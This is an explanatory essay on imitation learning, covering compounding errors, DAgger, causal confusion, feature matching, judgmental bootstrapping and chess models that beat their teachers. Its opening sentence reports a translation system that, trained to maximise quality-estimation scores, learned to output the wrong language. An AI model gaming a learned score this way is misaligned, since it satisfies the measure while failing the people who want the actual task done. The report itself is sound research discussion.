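These systems learn by copying but use a score to choose among their outputs. Quality-estimation models, which provide this kind of score, rewarded translations into the wrong language when Liu and colleagues trained a system to maximize the models' scores. The risk is smaller here because the score only picks from outputs that the imitator produced. The risk grows with the number of candidates, since a larger set is more likely to include a bad one that scores well.

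### A cat with three eyes

A model trained on sketches from the game *Quick, Draw!* shows how prediction handles input unlike its training data. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* introduces the model, sketch-rnn, which gives a probability distribution over the next pen movement at each step. The distribution uses a mixture of bell curves for where the pen goes and three probabilities for whether it draws, lifts or stops. Training lowers the log loss on what the player did next. To draw, the model samples a movement, treats it as the previous movement, and samples again, so an early error affects everything after it.

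Drawing models had difficulty learning when to stop, because a drawing has many pen movements but ends only once. Earlier researchers had given rare events extra weight by hand, such as 100 times the weight for stopping. The sketch-rnn paper instead padded every drawing with "finished" markers up to the length of the longest one, which gave the model many more examples of being finished.

One version of the model can also redraw a sketch by compressing it into a short list of numbers and drawing a new sketch from that list. When a version trained only on cat sketches was given a cat's face with three eyes, it drew a cat with two eyes. When it was given a sketch of a toothbrush, it drew something with the toothbrush's general shape and orientation, but with cat features such as ears, whiskers or feet.

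Both results follow from the training. Almost nobody in the training data drew a third eye, so the model predicts two. This corrects the drawing if the third eye was a mistake, but spoils it if the person wanted a three-eyed cat. The model can't distinguish the two cases, because its training rewards only predicting what cat drawings usually look like. It does worse with the toothbrush because it has only learned to continue drawings of cats.

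### The robot that should always fail

So far the imitator has been able to do anything the person could. Christiano's main objection to copying, in *Against mimicry* on Arbital, concerns an imitator that lacks some of the person's abilities. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over just as the person does.

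The robot should obviously stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so a robot that does it never matches the person, while a robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time. The KL divergence from the robot to the human is also lower for the robot that always fails. It is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0, for that robot, and infinite for a robot that ever succeeds slowly, because the person has zero probability of doing so. An observer would also find the slow robot easier to distinguish from the person.

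In the order that log loss uses, from the human to the robot, every option is infinitely bad, because the robot never succeeds quickly. To get a comparison, suppose the robot has a one in a million chance of a fast success whatever it does, and otherwise fails with probability f or succeeds slowly. The divergence is then

0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.000001) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / f)

The first term is the same for every f, and the second gets smaller as f rises, so the robot again scores best if it otherwise always fails. The total is then about 12.93, only slightly below the 12.96 for failing half the time, and it grows without limit as f approaches zero.

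Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, replied that a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would do what we want. Such a predictor considers many hypotheses about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those that predict the record well. Cohen accepted that it could fail like the robot if it had too little data or approximated the ideal badly. Otherwise, he argued, it will learn to do everything the person does that it is able to learn. He thought that wanting the robot simply to solve the task amounts to wanting a more capable kind of safe AI, which would be better than an imitator if anyone could build it.

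A small change to the example supports Cohen's reply. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of fast success only when it tries to stack the blocks, it minimises log loss by trying 95% of the time, and nearly all of those attempts succeed slowly. The reply also works well for systems that output text, since a model can type anything a person can. It works less well for the original robot, whose arm could be too slow to match the person even if the robot's predictions were perfect.

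Text models are limited too, because they can't always work out what the person would write. Suppose people answer a hard multiplication correctly 95% of the time and otherwise write "I don't know". A model that can only narrow the answer down to 1,000 numbers gets the lowest log loss by giving each number 0.095% and "I don't know" 5%. If it samples, it is wrong about 95% of the time. If it picks the most probable output, it always writes "I don't know", giving up like the robot.

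Christiano thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximisation, for example by training the robot to maximise a rater's score, but he also looked for ways to keep imitation. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person changes the demonstration. An AI evaluator tries to tell the person's attempts from the robot's. The robot tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the robot while still completing the task. The person would therefore learn to stack blocks slowly, which the robot could copy. Only the person tries to bring about anything in the world, which is the attraction of imitation. But the method fails if the two have no way of doing the task in common, as when they have to cross a room and the person can only walk while the robot can only crawl.

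### Comparing only what matters

Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests another repair, which is to score an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that the developer cares about. For instance, if a person answers questions with a number, the model could predict a bell curve and draw its answers from that. It would copy the average and spread of the person's answers, but not their preference for round numbers. A developer can also add this kind of score to log loss, so that the model still gets some credit for predicting the rest of the person's behaviour.

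For actions, the best-known version is the apprenticeship learning of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004). The developer lists some measurable features of behaviour, and the system looks for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. Gammelli and colleagues explain why this can be enough. Suppose the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. If two policies have average features μ₁ and μ₂, their rewards differ by at most

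‖w‖ × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. A policy that matches the features therefore earns the same reward as the person, and nobody needs to find out what the weights are. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same argument.

If the only feature is whether the blocks end up stacked, the robot best matches the expert by stacking them slowly 95% of the time and deliberately knocking them over the other 5%. This is far better than always failing. Christiano observes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the method never does better than the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features can measure.

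A problem arises when the developer adds the time taken as a second feature. Suppose a failed attempt takes 3 seconds, like the person's successes. If the developer records time in seconds, the robot matches the person most closely by failing 98% of the time, because a 7-second gap outweighs everything else. If the developer records time in minutes, the robot matches the person most closely by failing 6% of the time. So when the robot can't match every feature, which mismatch remains depends on the units. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) makes the general point that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the scaling of the features matches their true scaling.

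A single feature of human behavior that the learner can't match can also make it perform worse overall. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. The system may learn to identify human players by whether they collect stars. The AI then spends the game trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have scored as well as the person.

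Choosing the features brings back part of a goal. The list determines which differences count and the units determine how much, so choosing them requires a judgement about what the task is for. This is still milder than an explicit goal, because the system aims for the person's average on each feature and gains nothing by exceeding it. But the method doesn't constrain anything the list leaves out. A robot that matches the person on stacking and speed might put the blocks on somebody's hand. Arbital's page on selective metrics calls the method's safety unclear for this reason.

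A developer doesn't have to write the list of features by hand. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) took its features from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the language model being trained. The model wrote several continuations of a text, and training rewarded each one for having features like those of the human continuation and penalized it for resembling the model's other attempts. On coding and translation, this method beat ordinary training on demonstrations and matched reinforcement learning that checked the answers directly. It also reached a lower log loss on new text than either, while reinforcement learning made log loss worse.

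Here the network's earlier training determines the choice of features, which is hard to inspect. Jelassi and colleagues want features so rich that only a model with the same distribution as the human text can match them all. With such features, the best match would again write "I'm embarrassed" one time in ten.

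## Errors that build up when the copy acts

Log loss measures how well a model predicts a person's actions in situations that the person got into. Once the model takes over, its own actions determine which situations it encounters next. A driving model that steers slightly too far left soon reaches a position the human driver was never in, where its training gives it little guidance. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, which can take the car further off course. Researchers call this compounding error.

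Errors build up this way only when one decision affects the next input. A system that imitates a judge on unrelated cases gets the same next case regardless of how it ruled on the last one. But a language model predicts each word from the words it has already written, so a mistake early in a translation can affect the rest.

### ALVINN

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. The first version, which Pomerleau describes in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

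Pomerleau hoped to train later versions of the network on a person's driving, but warned that it would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that the human driver keeps to the middle of the road during training, so the network never gets examples of how to recover when it strays.

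Pomerleau solved this by making 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted sideways by up to 1.75 metres in either direction, and adjusting the driver's steering direction to suit each one. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that weren't in the training data.

The driver never demonstrated those 14 corrections. Pomerleau could calculate them because geometry determines how to steer back to the middle of a road. Nobody has a similar formula for recovering from a mistake in a half-finished translation.

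### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the imitator acts differently from the person at step t, measured in the situations the person gets into, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

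Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same situations as the person would be. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays up to 1 extra on that step and every later one. Its total extra cost is at most

ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, which means every step could be wrong. That happens if all the errors fall on the first step, so the imitator always starts with a mistake, and it never recovers. If the error rate is 1% at every step and the imitator still never recovers, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wrong steps. If the imitator recovers immediately from each mistake, it averages 1 wrong step.

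Task length matters much more when an imitator doesn't recover from its mistakes. Over 10 steps, the same imitator averages about 0.5 wrong steps if it never recovers and 0.1 if it always does. Over 100 steps, it makes about 70 times as many wrong steps if it never recovers, but only 10 times as many if it always does.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a better bound for tasks where recovery is possible. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over right after it. Suppose the imitator does the first part of the task and the person does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who acts at only one step, so it adds at most u times the chance that the imitator acts differently there. If the person starts out doing the whole task, then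 after T such moves the imitator does all of it, and the extra cost is at most uTε.

If the person could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, so the cost can again grow as T²ε.

In the better bound, however, ε has a different meaning. It is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, and demonstrations alone don't reveal this rate. Even if a person could recover from a mistake, the imitator has to have learned how to do so.

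### Asking the person what to do next

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues designed to lower this error rate. It works as follows:

1. The person does the task, and the developer trains a model on the recording.
2. The model does the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The person says what they would have done in each of those situations.
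4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, and finally keeps the model that performs best in validation.

The first few models may get into situations that a better model never would, so the person can share control in the early rounds.

The guarantee comes from treating each round as a test of a model trained on all the previous rounds. As the collection grows, the average error over these tests approaches the lowest error that any single model of that type could achieve on the collected data. At least one of the models must therefore do about that well in the situations it creates. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T and assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

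Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A model trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps didn't help because they were all similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the model never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A model trained on its play often got stuck against obstacles because the training data had no examples of what to do there. Models trained with DAgger got stuck too, but in later rounds they learned to get out.

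DAgger helped less in a test on reading handwritten words, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model used its guess at each letter to help identify the next, but only a small part of its input depended on these guesses, so errors had less chance to build up.

DAgger needs a person who can respond to whatever the model does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that this may be impossible for driving, since a half-trained model gets into situations too dangerous for a human driver.

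### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also predict the right action for the wrong reason. de Haan and colleagues imagine a network that learns to drive from recordings of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so the light is already on in most frames where the driver is braking. The network can match the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. When it drives the car itself, the light never comes on, so it never brakes.

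In one set of experiments, researchers added the previous action to what a model could see, for example by displaying it as a number in the corner of a video game's screen. In every task, the models with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the models without it or failed completely. In Pong, the model that saw the number predicted new demonstrations better but played worse.

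The paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game GTA V. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other model did and had almost twice as many collisions. A developer comparing the two models on recordings would therefore have chosen the one that drove worse.

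Pomerleau had already dealt with a form of this problem. ALVINN's first version had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and it received its answer for the previous image as an input. The answer almost never changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned just to copy that input. Pomerleau prevented this by setting the input randomly early in training.

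A model trained on court records could make the same mistake if its input included the summary of facts from the judge's published opinion.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then trying different subsets in the actual task. The developer keeps the subset that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert. On two simple control tasks, the reward version needed only tens of trial runs to perform nearly as well as models without the misleading input. The expert version needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger on those tasks, but didn't work for the Atari games. The more successful version therefore needs a reward, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

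### Treating a guess as evidence

The driving network failed because it had a misleading input, but an imitator can also fail because it lacks information that the person had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert was told.

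When the expert opens a box, the model can correctly predict that the prize is inside. The model can only pick at random when it has to choose a box itself. But if it then treats its own choice as the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the correct probability is still 50%.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and show that it can persist even when the model gets feedback. In their next example, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model is given all these numbers but not which machine is best.

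Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if another machine is the best one, so the model should divide its odds for machine 3 against any other machine by 3. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine when it is the best one. The odds therefore double, and the model assigns machine 3 a higher probability after losing than it did before.

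Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds in which the model makes this mistake, and in two of them it settles on the wrong machine. In three other runs, the model learns only from the payouts that follow its choices, and by the end of each it is mostly choosing the best machine.

Language models can make the same mistake because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier output. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If a model guesses that sentence and then treats it as human writing, it will continue as though the writer knew what was on the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes clear what the writer knew, but large when the text is ambiguous.

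Their solution resembles DAgger. During training the model acts on its own choices, while an expert who knows the hidden information supplies the action they would have taken. But the expert is needed for a different reason. DAgger becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, and it would hardly be needed if the model's predictions were perfect. Without further assumptions, a more powerful model and more recordings can't fix self-delusion, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's different choice.

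*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes both errors to a hidden factor that affects the expert's actions and the imitator's observations. In the driving example, this factor is the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light.

### When recordings are enough

DAgger and the remedies for these causal errors all require either a person to consult or practice at the task, in addition to recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on recordings alone, with log loss, can do much better than the T² bound suggests.

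Their main result is for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the developer has n demonstrations and chooses from a finite set of policies Π that includes the demonstrator's own. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and R is the highest total reward possible. T doesn't appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a destination, a longer journey doesn't require more demonstrations. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

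This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues ask how low that rate gets with a fixed number of demonstrations. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 100 times as many decisions as a recording of 10 steps, and if the same rule produced all of them, each one helps the model learn it. If the chance of making any mistake during a run is 10% for both lengths, the error rate is about 1% per step in the short task and 0.01% in the long one.

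Log loss helps because its sum over a recording reflects the probability the model gives to the person's whole sequence of actions. Training therefore lowers the chance that the model departs from the person's actions at any point in the run. That chance is the same whether measured in the situations the person encounters or those the model encounters, since the two are identical until the model's first mistake.

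The result requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using another neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same design, which nobody can do with a human expert. The policy also has to use largely the same rule throughout the task. If every step needs its own rule, the T² growth can return, and DAgger can help.

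Consistency may be the hardest condition for people to meet. When the demonstrator's choices vary, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and consulting the expert doesn't remove this worst case. The growth is slower if no single action affects the final result much. Translators and judges vary in their choices, so the results for inconsistent demonstrators are more relevant to them.

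In the experiments, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow for closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex rule. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction with an expert to help in practice. In their two-step example, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A model trained on recordings has to learn the hard step, while a model trained with DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

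### When tiny errors grow

A model that chooses among words or buttons can match a person exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if an error of one millimetre grows by 10% at each step, it reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

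This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die away on their own, like the motion of a ball in a bowl. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any imitator that comes close to the expert's actions therefore risks making its own errors grow in one of the two systems.

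On a simulated system of this kind, sending either no commands or random ones eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained imitators that Simchowitz and colleagues tested. Both approaches were worse at first, but their errors didn't build up.

These findings are compatible with the earlier bounds, which count how often the imitator's action differs from the person's. An imitator that is always slightly off therefore counts as wrong at every step. With ε = 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound is T², which is larger than the greatest possible loss over the whole task, so it is uninformative. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is uninformative too, because the imitator is certain to depart from the expert at some point. With continuous actions, the size of each error matters, and so does whether the system makes it shrink or grow.

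The result that errors can grow exponentially in stable systems applies only to imitators whose actions change smoothly with the current situation and have at most a fixed amount of randomness. Other imitators can avoid this growth. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, no way of learning from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case. But ordinary behavioural cloning can work if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations around the expert's usual path.

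### Practising with disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices in robotics prevent errors from growing exponentially. In one, action chunking, the model plans several actions at once and carries them out before checking the situation again. In a stable system, small errors can die away between checks because the model isn't reacting to them and making them worse. Many robot arms are close to stable in this sense, because the model only chooses where the hand should go and a separate, faster controller moves it there.

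Acting for too long without looking is risky. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes an extreme case, in which a program replayed a person's recorded actions in an online video game. The replay seemed to work at first, but it failed because random network delays soon put the actions out of step with the game. An agent that kept watching the screen corrected for the delays and completed the task.

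When the system is unstable, chunking isn't enough, so Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances to the expert's actions while the expert performs the task. The recordings then include small errors and the expert's responses to them. Like ALVINN's shifted images, this shows the model how to recover from errors, but the expert supplies the corrections, so nobody has to calculate them. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need repeated rounds of training and questioning the expert. Their proof assumes the expert can recover from small disturbances.

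Zhang and colleagues tested adding noise on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, enough noise improved performance about as much as more complicated methods that train in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its partly trained models performed the task badly and so collected less useful data.

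## When the copy does better than the person

An imitator can do better than the person it copies, although compounding errors can also make it worse. A tired or distracted expert may judge the same case differently from one day to the next. A model that learns what the expert usually does can avoid those lapses.

Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, which means replacing an expert with a statistical model fitted to the expert's own judgments. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later a US vice-president, who suggested using linear models to work out what corn judges had in mind. A linear model multiplies each feature, such as the length of an ear or the size of its kernels, by a number called a weight and adds up the results. To copy a corn judge, a statistician finds the weights whose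 totals come closest to the judge's own scores, without needing to know how well the corn later grew.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg wanted a way to improve expert judgment where nobody has reliable records of outcomes. One example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judging which callers are in most danger. To test the method, though, Goldberg needed a task with known answers.

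The test used 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared the model's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses.

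Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the psychologist they copied. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, the models won 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, they won 72%.

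These gains are small, and everyone did badly on the task. A linear formula fitted directly to the diagnoses scored 0.46, so copying closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between the typical psychologist and that formula. Closing the rest would have required knowing some of the diagnoses.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, which was better than copying one of them. A model of this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. This makes sense if modelling helps by removing noise, because averaging had already removed much of it. However, having 29 psychologists rate every patient is expensive, and Goldberg suggested that a model of their average could be a cheap replacement.

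### When to expect a gain

An equation from psychology's "lens model" shows when the copy will beat the expert:

judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G·Re

All four terms are correlations:

- Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the available information.
- Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own judgments. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of consistency.
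- G is how closely the predictions of those two formulas agree. It is high if the judge gives each piece of information about the right weight.
- C is how closely the errors of the two formulas agree. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formulas leave out.

Suppose G is 0.8, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.48 × 0.7, or 0.34. But if C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.17, which raises the judge's accuracy to 0.51. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the judge is more accurate than the model whenever C is above about 0.25.

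For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's study, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, while knowledge that the linear model missed raised it by about 0.05. Many clinicians believed that psychosis showed up in patterns across several MMPI scores, which a linear model can't represent. Any accuracy the typical psychologist gained from those patterns was less than the amount lost to inconsistency.

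Rs can also be low because a judge consistently follows a rule too complicated for a linear formula to capture. The copy then loses skill along with the noise. The form of the model can matter a lot, as a study by Libby that Dawes describes shows. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg then reanalysed the data, changing only the scale of the ratios, which had a few extreme values, and 72% of the models beat the officers.

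### What later studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 versions of such tasks in 78 papers. On average, people's accuracy was 0.55 and that of models of them was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less experienced. It was smaller when people had to find or interpret the information themselves instead of receiving it as numbers. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the models weren't tested on new cases.

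*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks chosen to resemble real decisions, excluding studies that gave people feedback during the task. The models did better than the people in 42 of the tasks, by an average of 0.07. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. In one study of temperature and rainfall forecasts, the gain was zero on all four tasks.

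So the gain is common but often small, and it is least certain for the people a developer would most want to copy. It also depends on the person being right on average. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The features they recorded did contain useful information, which could be extracted by fitting a formula to survival times. A model of the doctors' ratings couldn't extract it, because the model was fitted only to the ratings, which didn't reflect that information. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's comparison, the model's gain over the doctors was −0.01.

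### Random weights also beat the experts

The obvious explanation for bootstrapping is that the model captures the expert's wisdom and drops the noise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by building formulas that used none of the expert's weights. They put the same information on a common scale and chose the size of each weight at random, keeping only its direction, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five studies, and also tried giving everything equal weight.

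| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from Goldberg's study | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
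| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, random weights beat the judges in four of the studies and tied with them in the fifth. They also did about as well overall as the models of the judges. Equal weights beat those models in every study. The best-fitting formula looks strongest, but it was tested on the same cases it was fitted to. On new cases, its accuracy in the three studies of students fell to 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38, below equal weights. The comparison for faculty ratings is the weakest because the judges' figure comes from only 23 students.

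Random weights work because the exact weights matter much less than people expect. If x and y are unrelated measurements on the same scale, the totals x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.8. The two formulas therefore rank most cases in a similar order, even though the weight of x relative to y is four times as large in the second as in the first.

This result weakens the hope that a copy would preserve an expert's fine judgment about what matters most. It supports the idea that consistency helps, because a random formula is perfectly consistent too. The experts' main contribution was knowing which features to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were good at this and bad at combining the information afterwards.

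But these were short lists of numbers. Nobody could translate a sentence by choosing random weights for its words, so the result doesn't rule out that a neural network learns something specific from a translator.

### Predicting the judge and predicting the defendant

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied a decision with much higher stakes. Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, and the study's main analysis counts this failure to return as crime.

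One of their models predicted this risk from a defendant's record and current charges. In a simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model learned from what defendants did after their release, not from human decisions, so its results show what a developer can gain by predicting an outcome instead of imitating a person.

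Another model predicted how likely the judges were to release each defendant. Releasing the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release also led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions, with the same number of people in jail. The reduction was smaller than with the model that predicted crime.

Unlike the model, the judges had seen the defendants in court. If what they saw had helped enough, C would have been high and the judges would have beaten their copy. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

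Both comparisons are missing data. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released, so there is no outcome to check when a model would release someone the judge jailed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

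Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let the model choose 10 more to jail. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. This method never requires guessing what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but it can only test a model that is stricter than the lenient judge.

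The simulation behind the headline figures had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This is too optimistic if judges jailed people because of real warning signs missing from the records. The researchers also tried more pessimistic assumptions, and the model still did better than the judges unless the jailed defendants were much riskier than released defendants with similar records.

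Judges may also care about things that the crime model doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave a child without a caregiver. A copy of the judges would learn some of this, because it affects their decisions. The crime model wouldn't account for it unless somebody added it to the goal.

### Chess players who outvote themselves

Chess makes it easier to test whether an imitator can beat every person it learned from, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game. They never saw a board or the rules, and nobody told them which moves were good.

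Zhang and colleagues trained each model on players below a certain rating, then measured its strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier settings. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. When they sampled their moves at the normal temperature, neither was rated higher than the best players it had learned from.

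One explanation is that the copy can act like a majority vote of the people it learned from. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one, so two of the three find the best move in every position. A model that samples from their moves finds it two-thirds of the time, no more often than each player does. A model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. But if all three players make the same blunder, that model makes it too.

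The example also shows why sampling can't produce the gain. If every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, the model's average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this, and also that a low temperature can improve on a single expert whose mistakes are random. Goldberg had that situation in mind, with one psychologist who has good and bad days.

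Most of the improvement came from a few important positions. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time instead of 23%. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one mistake, and other weak players usually make their mistakes in different positions.

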